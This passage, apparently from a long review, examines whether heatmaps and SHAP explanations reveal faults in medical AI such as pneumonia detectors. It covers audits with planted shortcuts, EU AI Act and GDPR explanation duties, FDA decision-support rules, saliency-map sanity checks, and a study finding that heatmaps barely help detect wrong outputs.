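An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may have only films without one. On such films, the heatmaps of flawed and sound networks scored 0.35 to 0.39 for similarity with three methods and 0.75 with the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown fault. The evidence is less decisive, since 0.35 is a weak resemblance on their own scale and the heatmaps must have differed in some way. But two networks can differ for harmless reasons, and an auditor usually has only the network she is checking. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same situation and concludes that some explanations may be effective. But a measurable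 difference is useful only if the auditor can work out what it means.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Besides heatmaps, they tested concept scores, which measure how far an output depends on a concept the auditor chooses, and lists of the training images that most influenced an output. The table gives the median ratings.

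| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, each type of explanation lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, so the explanations may have raised some doubt, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. A one-point difference is also hard to interpret here, because people with a warning and no explanation rated the flawed model above the sound one. Most participants were not professional auditors. Professionals might do better, especially if they could experiment on the model.

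The planted faults help to explain why real audits have succeeded. When DeGrave and colleagues examined the covid detectors, they already had reason to suspect text on the films, because an earlier pneumonia network might have used it. The dermatology audit is harder to explain this way, because nobody had previously reported that those classifiers depended on skin texture or colour balance. Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual images, which may be better at exposing unsuspected faults. But the dermatology audit had no planted faults, so it isn't clear how many faults the dermatologists missed.

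Some faults are easier to find without explaining the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of a radiograph, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate films with covid from those without, a model could learn to use that property too. A popular public dataset had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that flags suspect films for review before training begins. These checks work well for invisible faults, but somebody has to think of the property to check first.

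### The auditor's own expectations

Auditors are open to confirmation bias too, and Žigutytė and colleagues warn that it can lead researchers to overestimate a model when they read its heatmaps. In the covid audit, the heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some films and the markers in others. A developer who hoped to release the model could have focused on the lungs, while a critic could have focused on the markers. Both face the same interpretability gap as a doctor.

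An auditor's methods are her main protection against false reassurance. A rule for selecting cases stops her from choosing only the films that support her view. Random patches show how much the score varies when nothing important has changed. She can also write down what she expects before an experiment, so that a surprising result counts against her view. An audit can also take more time than any clinic could spend on one patient. The dermatologists took about half an hour to review 20 pairs, so the 960 pairs in the main comparison would have taken each of them about 24 hours. Training each generative model took between a week and a month.

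The form on which experts record their findings can reintroduce bias. The dermatologists described differences in their own words, so they could mention the pink tint. For the bowel-cancer classifier, Žigutytė and colleagues gave the pathologists a checklist of relevant tissue features and told them which image was the original. A checklist makes answers easier to compare but is poorly suited to finding features nobody expected. Free description is also limited, because the dermatologists could report only what they could see and name. As a safeguard, a hospital could borrow from Adebayo and colleagues and plant a fault in a copy of the model without telling the auditors. If they missed it, the hospital would have little reason to rely on a clean report on the original model.

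Independent auditors also need access to the model. DeGrave and colleagues could not examine several prominent skin-cancer classifiers because the developers declined to share them. They did audit five, including a 2018 version of a classifier that later gained European approval. Its developers withheld the latest version because they planned to sell it.

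## The case for explanations in regulation

Auditors who depend on a developer's goodwill can examine only what the developer chooses to share. A law can force a company to open its records, and many supporters of explainable AI want the law to require explanations as well. They argue that nobody can hold a system's makers and users to account without explanations. A regulator who suspects that a pneumonia detector relies on the portable marker needs to find out before ordering a recall. If the detector misses a pneumonia and the patient sues, the court has to decide whether the maker, the hospital or the doctor was at fault. Patients can hardly dispute a decision if they don't know the grounds for it. BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, makes this last argument about unfair or mistaken decisions on credit, insurance, jobs and housing in *Consumers' right to explanation under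 AI decision-making* (2026). It also warns that companies using obscure algorithms may escape proper scrutiny.

In 2021, however, Ghassemi and colleagues cautioned against making explainability a requirement for clinical use, and Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to concentrate on safety and effectiveness, with more clinical trials. If post-hoc explanations are unreliable, a legal duty to supply them could lead regulators to reject an accurate system because it has none, or approve a poor one because it provides a heatmap.

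Much of this disagreement is about what the law should require companies to reveal. Disclosure about a system covers facts that are the same for every patient, such as its training data, measured accuracy and known limits, while an explanation of an output, such as a heatmap, covers one result for one patient. The main rules in the European Union and the United States mostly require disclosure, and none mentions heatmaps.

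### What a European hospital will have to receive

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A lawyer interviewed in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) says an AI medical device is high-risk if an independent assessor has to approve it. In practice, that includes most software that analyses scans for disease.

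These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products in the Act's Annex I, and on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the original dates as August 2027 and August 2026, respectively. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using today's pneumonia detector for years without these duties applying to it.

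The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer (the organisation using it, such as a hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker's instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's technical means of providing information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable". On a plain reading, a maker must describe a heatmap if its product has one, but need not add one.

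The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explainability techniques among the engineering practices that help to meet Article 13. A heatmap could help, but it could not satisfy the article by itself. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 85 per cent" needs to know whether about 85 in 100 such patients really have pneumonia, and the heatmap doesn't show this. Good disclosure would probably be enough, but nobody can be sure because there is no official measure of sufficient transparency. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

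Article 14 gives heatmaps their best support in the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording. A maker must enable the people overseeing a system to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
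- disregard or override the output.

A heatmap is an interpretation tool, and heat over the portable marker could help a doctor notice abnormal behaviour. But the Act gives such tools as an example without requiring them, and a doctor can override an output without one. The duty about automation bias may even count against a heatmap. If a well-placed patch of heat leads the doctor to check the film less carefully, it has helped her interpret the output but also made her more likely to follow it blindly. A maker who wanted to meet both duties would have to test how the heatmap behaves when the model is wrong and include the results in the instructions.

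A related duty on training already applies, but the EU has weakened it. The Act originally required makers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support it. This is a problem for defenders of explanations such as Cinà and colleagues, who rely on training to prevent clinicians from misreading them.

Articles 13 and 14 may also change before they apply to any medical device. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) objects that lawmakers exempted industrial AI from the high-risk rules but refused to exempt medical technology. Yet the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the safety law covering a product already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which duties to limit. The European Commission's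 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by revising medical device law and the AI Act's list of products together. The lawyer in Eglovitch's article expects this to make device law the main law for medical AI.

### Which patients can demand an explanation

Only the European Commission's *Article 86* gives a right to the person affected by a decision. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used a high-risk system to make the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

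The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III, not medical devices as such. A patient whose pneumonia the software missed therefore has no claim under it, but a patient may have one if triage software sent them to the back of the queue. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) describes how the Commission proposes to distinguish the two kinds of system.

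| Use of the software | Annex III use? | Can Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumonia on radiographs | No | No |
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting patients into early and advanced disease by their gait | Yes, as biometric categorisation | Yes |
| Setting the price of health insurance | Yes | Yes |
| Managing appointments | No | No |

Some triage software is also a medical device, and Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both Annex I and Annex III to it. Its maker might argue for Annex I alone, since one sentence of the draft, quoted by Eglovitch, says that such systems will be classified under that annex. Osborne Clarke's reading seems better, because the Omnibus itself provides for systems that fall under both annexes, and triage remains on the Annex III list even when the software is also a medical device. The draft also suggests that one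 module with a listed use can bring a whole system under Annex III. If a pneumonia detector came with a module that ranked emergency patients, the missed patient might have a claim after all.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027, and a hospital could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then.

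Article 86 requires the hospital to explain what part the software played and what the decision was mainly based on. A heatmap would not do this. The hospital might tell the woman in the queue that the software rated her as non-urgent based on her temperature, pulse and blood oxygen, that a nurse accepted the rating, and that patients with this rating wait until the urgent cases have been dealt with. General disclosure would not be enough, because she has asked about her own case. The hospital could answer her without examining the model's internal workings if it knew which of her data the software had used and what the nurse had done with the rating.

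### What the Court of Justice expects

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, reads this as referring to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision made solely by automated means has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

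The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes such an assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm alone is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

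The word "actually" in effect means that an explanation must be faithful. An explanation that only looks sensible would not meet this requirement, and a heatmap whose faithfulness is untested would be a weak response to it. Even a faithful heatmap would not close the interpretability gap.

SHAP charts at least name the data, but they do not provide the comparison that the Court suggests. For the 82-year-old surgical patient, SHAP attributed 30 points of risk to low oxygen, yet normal oxygen would have lowered her score by more than 40 points. The hospital could give her the right figure by changing the oxygen value and running the model again. This tests the model directly instead of approximating it, although the figure would still describe the model's score rather than her real risk.

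Most patients fall outside this rule because a doctor makes the final decision. But that depends on how much the doctor relies on the software's output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A hospital whose doctors approve almost every output without looking at the films might owe explanations that a more careful hospital would not. The rule could also change, as proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

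### The American exemption

US law treats a clinician's ability to check a recommendation as a reason for less regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The latest guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued only three weeks earlier. It is not binding, but it describes how the agency reads the law. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a consultancy, lists the four conditions that software must meet:

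1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a device such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it for an individual patient.

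The pneumonia detector fails the first condition because it analyses a radiograph. It remains a medical device however good its heatmap is, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Under the guidance, the same distinction applies to software that drafts radiology reports. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis, but it does intend to enforce them if the program analyses the image to produce the findings.

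Explanations could make a legal difference to software that works from health records. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that such software or its labelling include the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review also lists the software's limitations and some context about the individual patient. All of these except the patient context are disclosures about the system, and neither source lists a SHAP chart.

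It is doubtful that this kind of disclosure satisfies the statute's wording. A doctor may know that a model was trained on 40,000 patients at three hospitals and still not know why it gave this patient a high score. She can judge whether the model is reliable in general, but she can't review the basis of this particular recommendation. A SHAP chart appears to show that basis, but if the chart is unfaithful to the model, she will be reviewing the wrong one. An interpretable model fits the statute better than disclosure or a SHAP chart because the doctor can repeat the calculation.

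The exemption also gives companies a reason to overstate how explainable their software is. If the FDA accepted any chart of influential features as the basis of a recommendation, a company could avoid device regulation by adding one, and doctors would see a reassuring chart beside an output that no regulator had examined. The FDA limits this danger by reading the other conditions narrowly. For example, it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it regulates the same software as a device when the software predicts an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency now treats time-critical use as a reason to doubt that a professional can independently review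 the basis for a recommendation, though the agency has not defined "time-critical".

### Guidance that asks for less, and for more

Regulators have also issued non-binding advice on transparency. In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. Their principles call for clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. A heatmap alone would therefore fall well short of the principles, and the maker of a black-box device can follow them without one if it discloses the other information.

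The FUTURE-AI guideline (2025), by Lekadir and colleagues, reflects the consensus of 117 experts from 50 countries and treats explainability as one of six principles for trustworthy medical AI. It advises developers to work out with future users whether they need explanations and what kind would help, and then to test whether the explanations are correct and how they affect the people who see them. A heatmap might meet this standard if it had been tested, but not if it were simply added by default. Where users did not need explanations, disclosure would be enough. The standard is stricter on heatmaps than any of the laws, and it comes closest to answering the critics because it treats false reassurance as something to test for.

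### A formality, or an output that nobody can contest

Poorly drafted rules could easily turn explanation into a formality. Grad-CAM needs no retraining and little computing power, so a company facing a vague duty to explain could add a heatmap and claim to have complied. The regulator still wouldn't know whether the highlighted patches meant anything. A hospital might also use the heatmap to shift blame for a missed pneumonia to the doctor. It could argue that the doctor had seen the heatmap and accepted the output anyway, even though in experiments explanations have failed to protect clinicians from wrong outputs.

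Without explanations, patients may lose contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected if it is wrong. How much they need an explanation for this depends on the decision. A man who doubts that he has pneumonia can ask for a second radiologist or a CT scan, and either could show that the software was wrong even if he never learns how it works. Someone who disputes her place in a queue or the price of her insurance has no such independent test, so she needs to know the grounds of the decision in order to challenge them. The line between Annex I and Annex III roughly follows this difference, though it looks arbitrary to a patient.

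Suppose the woman in the emergency department has a blood oxygen level of 88 per cent, but a nurse types 98 and the software rates her as non-urgent. If the hospital shows her the data it entered, she or her family can spot the mistake. A nurse can then correct the figure, run the software again and see whether the rating changes. The woman can contest the output this way without a heatmap or a SHAP chart, but she could not do it with accuracy figures alone.

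Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability do not serve patients' interests. In an earlier paper, *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), they set out what patients need to know to contest a diagnosis: how the system uses their data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how work is divided between the system and the health professionals. A heatmap contains almost none of this information. For example, it cannot show that a model misses more pneumonias in women than in men, because finding that out requires counting errors across many patients. The argument supports disclosure, but it also exposes a weakness in Article 13, under which makers must give this information to the hospital but patients have no right to see it.

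Courts need evidence more than they need a heatmap on the doctor's screen. An expert witness can produce a post-hoc explanation years after the output if the radiograph and the exact version of the model have been kept. The expert could generate heatmaps by several methods, then cover the portable marker and see whether the score changes, which would give the court far more information than the single heatmap the doctor saw. Under the AI Act, makers will have to keep technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for a system's automatic logs is only six months. A cancer that screening missed may be found two years after the mammogram, when the logs from that day could already be gone.

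## Whether heatmaps show what the model used and when it is wrong

An expert witness who applies several heatmap methods to an old radiograph may get several different pictures. Before relying on any of them, she needs to know how faithfully each one reflects what the network used. The doctor who saw the original heatmap needed to know whether a plausible map made the output "pneumonia" more likely to be right. A method can be faithful and still not help the doctor, because a faithful heatmap can accompany a wrong output.

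### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

Researchers have no correct heatmap to check against for a large network, so they test indirectly whether a heatmap shows what the network used. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it must change when that learning is erased. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers. After each step they redrew the heatmaps and compared them with the originals.

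Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed when the weights were randomized. The plain gradient, which records how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed much the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from black, gave a mixed result. Its positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the difference.

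In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of small images of digits and clothing and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. A medical equivalent would be assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the heatmaps looked the same as after training on the correct labels, they could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis. The Guided Backpropagation heatmaps changed somewhat, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

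Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a standard tool that traces sharp changes in brightness without a network or training data. Its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. On a chest radiograph, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the heart and the border of any consolidation, and a doctor could easily mistake the result for an informed explanation.

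Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights. In Draelos and Carin's example, Grad-CAM produced a blank map although two cells had contributed to the score. That blank map also depends on the weights, so a method can pass the test and still show the evidence in the wrong place.

### The same tests on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues brought the randomisation test to radiology in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They applied eight heatmap methods to networks trained on two public collections of chest radiographs, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung). They randomised the networks' weights, measured how well the maps matched radiologists' marks, and checked whether separately trained networks gave similar maps for the same radiograph.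 Every method failed at least one of these tests.

The matching scores in the table run from 0 to 1. A map scores well if it covers the pixels that radiologists marked and few others.

| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of radiologists' marks on other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
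| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Averaging the radiologists' marks gives one blurred shape that is the same for every patient and can be produced without looking at the film. On pneumonia, this shape still beat seven of the eight heatmap methods. A heatmap can therefore overlap a radiologist's outline fairly well just because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the chest. This weakens the many papers that offer such overlap as evidence that a model works properly.

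XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, matched the marks best but failed the randomisation test on both collections. A developer who chose a method by how sensible its maps looked would have picked XRAI, even though its maps depended too little on what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed that test on both collections, but on pneumothorax it did not match the marks significantly better than the average shape did.

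Guided Backpropagation also passed on both, although it had failed in a 2018 study. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if randomising the network changed the method's map at least as much as switching to another patient's film would. The results may differ because the 2018 study used different images and set no such threshold, so a single pass or fail is weak evidence about a method.

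The comparison between separately trained networks is harder to interpret because two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of a film, in which case faithful maps should differ. The comparison still matters to a hospital because a retrained version of its software could be just as accurate but show doctors a different map for the same patient.

In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest radiographs in ways that lowered the AUC of a commercial prototype by 8.6 per cent without affecting its heatmaps. Experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 45 per cent of the time. This can happen with Grad-CAM when the evidence against a disease grows, because the displayed map leaves that evidence out. The result shows that a heatmap can stay the same when the model's output changes, but because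 the images were altered deliberately, it gives little indication of how often this happens with ordinary films.

### Radiologists as the yardstick

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with human experts. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on radiographs from Stanford, and three others marked the same findings to show how well a person could do. A method scored a hit if the hottest point of its map fell inside the outline.

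Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29 per cent lower than the radiologists', and 66 per cent lower for lung lesions. It did worse on small findings and complicated shapes, as expected, because its heatmap is a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the radiograph. It did much better on consolidation, where its highlighted areas overlapped the reference outlines more closely than the three radiologists' own outlines did. Most arguments about heatmaps therefore rely on one of the easier cases, a highlighted patch over a pneumonia.

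These comparisons measure plausibility. A poor score could mean that the network used something other than the finding, in which case a faithful map would not highlight the finding, or that the network used the finding and the map misplaced it. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which had happened. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the network had an AUC of 0.969, yet the map's hottest point was on a device only 36 per cent of the time. The devices are easy to see, so the network may have used them and the map may be wrong, or the network may have recognised the kind of bedside film on which devices usually appear.

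Three-dimensional scans may be even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, one radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of a conventional network, 50 from each of three datasets. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. A single rater is a weak basis for exact figures, and the researchers were comparing Grad-CAM with their own method, but zero out of 150 is hard to interpret favorably.

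### What SHAP cannot guarantee

Tests on particular networks leave open whether a method might be reliable in general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares $\phi_j$ that it gives to the features add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output, as they did for the 82-year-old surgical patient:

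$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the method gives each feature the share it would get alone.

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower a model's score for her patient, and has only the SHAP values to go on. Call her sensitivity the chance that she recognises a model whose score falls, and her specificity the chance that she recognises one whose score rises, each taken for the model that suits her worst. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule she might use,

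$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

Suppose a model predicts risk from temperature alone. The average predicted risk is 20 per cent, and a patient with a temperature of 39 degrees has a predicted risk of 50 per cent. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average, a property called completeness, so temperature gets 30 percentage points. Two models can both fit these figures even if the risk is still rising at 39 degrees in one and has been falling since 38.5 in the other. Temperature gets the same SHAP value in both, so the doctor cannot tell from it whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the predicted risk.

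The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and some of the patients used to compute the average must have values outside the range the doctor is asking about. Second, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near this patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP gives the right answer for them.

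The result shows that a SHAP chart carries no guarantee unless somebody knows more about the model. It concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads about any given network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The images were digits, clothing and small photographs, and the experiments tested single pixels, whereas doctors care about regions. Neither the theorem nor the experiments covered Grad-CAM.

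They recommend instead changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would reveal a dependence on ten watermark pixels more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, provided that the model's output cannot jump too abruptly. An auditor who swaps the portable marker and watches the score is doing the same kind of test, but she needs few runs because she already knows which change she wants to examine.

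Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked when someone can learn anything about a model from an explanation of one of its outputs. An explanation rules out some of the models that the developer could have built and that would give this patient the same output. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining models are less complex as a group, measured by how well the group could fit random noise. A true explanation can fail this test by ruling out a few models and leaving a group that is just as complex.

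By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients are uninformative about smooth functions in general. SHAP values become informative when the trees are shallow, as do gradients when the function changes slowly and has no sharp bends. A developer can also make a patient's explanation informative by certifying that it holds for all similar patients. The results cover tabular data, though Günther and colleagues suspect the problem is more general. They find it hard to imagine that current explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act.

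This partly supports Rudin's argument, since a doctor can read a shallow tree without SHAP. But a model can be too complicated to read even if its outputs change gradually as its inputs change. A post-hoc explanation could add something for such a model if the developer had tested how abruptly the outputs change and disclosed the result with the explanation. A chart of influential features alone does not include that information.

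### Two networks at three sites

A doctor could tolerate fairly unfaithful heatmaps if they looked different when the output was wrong. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could be used for failure detection, which means picking out the outputs that are likely to be wrong when the true answer isn't known. They trained two networks on radiographs from the NIH, one with CheXNet's convolutional design and the other a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. They then ran both on 25,554 other radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of a radiograph with one of up to twelve findings as a decision, which made 303,768 decisions per network.

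The researchers counted a flag each time a network classified a finding as present. Between 47 and 66 per cent of flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also located, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 per cent of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1 per cent with the transformer. The radiologists' rate was 88.8 per cent. Rates varied widely across findings and sites. The convolutional network's rate was 96 per cent for an enlarged heart at the NIH, but only 5 per cent for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

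Hit rates cannot separate right flags from wrong ones, because a wrong flag has no disease to hit. The researchers therefore scored each map by its enrichment, which compares the heat inside the chest with the space that the chest takes up:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

$E$ is a region's share of the heat divided by its share of the image, which allows for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. If 80 per cent of the heat falls in a region that covers 50 per cent of the image, $E = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1.

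As a rival signal they used the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its probability $p$ and the cut-off $t$ for raising a flag:

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Calculating an output's margin does not require a heatmap. With a cut-off of 30 per cent, an output of 35 per cent has a margin of 0.23 and an output of 60 per cent has a margin of 1.25.

The table shows how well each signal separated right flags from wrong ones, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column shows the change when the researchers added enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence and how closely the network's outputs agreed between the film and its mirror image. They had fitted the detector on NIH patients, as a developer would before selling the software to other hospitals.

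| Network and site | Enrichment | Confidence | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

Confidence beat enrichment in every row, and adding enrichment to confidence made almost no difference. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site, so the study is unlikely to have missed a modest benefit.

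Grad-CAM suited the transformer badly and often highlighted the whole radiograph almost evenly. Chapagai and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which Grad-CAM was less faithful for transformers than for convolutional networks on lung CT scans. The transformer's result held when they repeated the analysis with LIME and SHAP on up to 500 radiographs per site, with enrichment still close to chance (AUCs between 0.470 and 0.544).

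### A relation that reversed

Enrichment carried some information for the convolutional network in Hanoi (AUC 0.618), but adding it to the detector did the most harm there. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those whose maps had more heat in the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat a concentrated map as a sign of error. It did the same in Hanoi, where flags with concentrated maps were more often right.

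The likely reason is that the two sites had different mixtures of findings and errors. In Hanoi, flags for an enlarged heart had the most concentrated maps, with a median enrichment of 1.94, while flags for infiltration (a vague shadowing of the lung) had a median of only 1.33. The network flagged infiltration 195 times there, but only 58 films showed it, so at least 70 per cent of those flags were wrong. Having many wrong flags with diffuse maps makes concentrated maps look trustworthy, even if the maps can't be used to tell which infiltration flags are wrong. When the researchers looked at one finding at a time, the typical AUC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

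The pooled figure would be of little use to a doctor reading a single X-ray, because she already knows which finding the software has flagged. If it flagged infiltration, she wants to know whether that flag is right, and the heatmap was close to useless for this at both sites. Her experience with heatmaps at one hospital could also mislead her at another.

Both networks passed the randomisation test. When the researchers replaced the final layer's weights with random numbers, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps therefore depended on what the networks had learned, but they did not reveal errors. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect flags. A confident false alarm arises because the network has detected image features that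 count strongly towards the disease, and those features usually lie in the chest, as they do when the disease is present.

### The heatmap as a diagnostic test

Doctors have a standard way to work out how far a test result should change their minds, and it applies to heatmaps too. Treat "the map looks plausible" as a positive test for "the flag is right". Then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{plausible})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{plausible})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{plausible}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

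In Hanoi the convolutional network raised 1,160 flags, of which 504 (43 per cent) were right and 656 were wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of the heatmaps look plausible, whether the flag is right or wrong. The doctor then sees about 454 plausible maps with right flags and 590 with wrong ones, so a flag with a plausible map still has a 43 per cent chance of being right. The likelihood ratio, which is the share of right flags with plausible maps divided by the share of wrong flags with plausible maps, is 1, so the map should not change her confidence in the flag. The same would be true if 99 per cent or 10 per cent of the maps in both groups looked plausible.

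Chapagai and colleagues also measured what happens if a hospital keeps only the half of its flags that score highest on one of the signals. The counts and likelihood ratios below follow from the study's false-flag rates in Hanoi.

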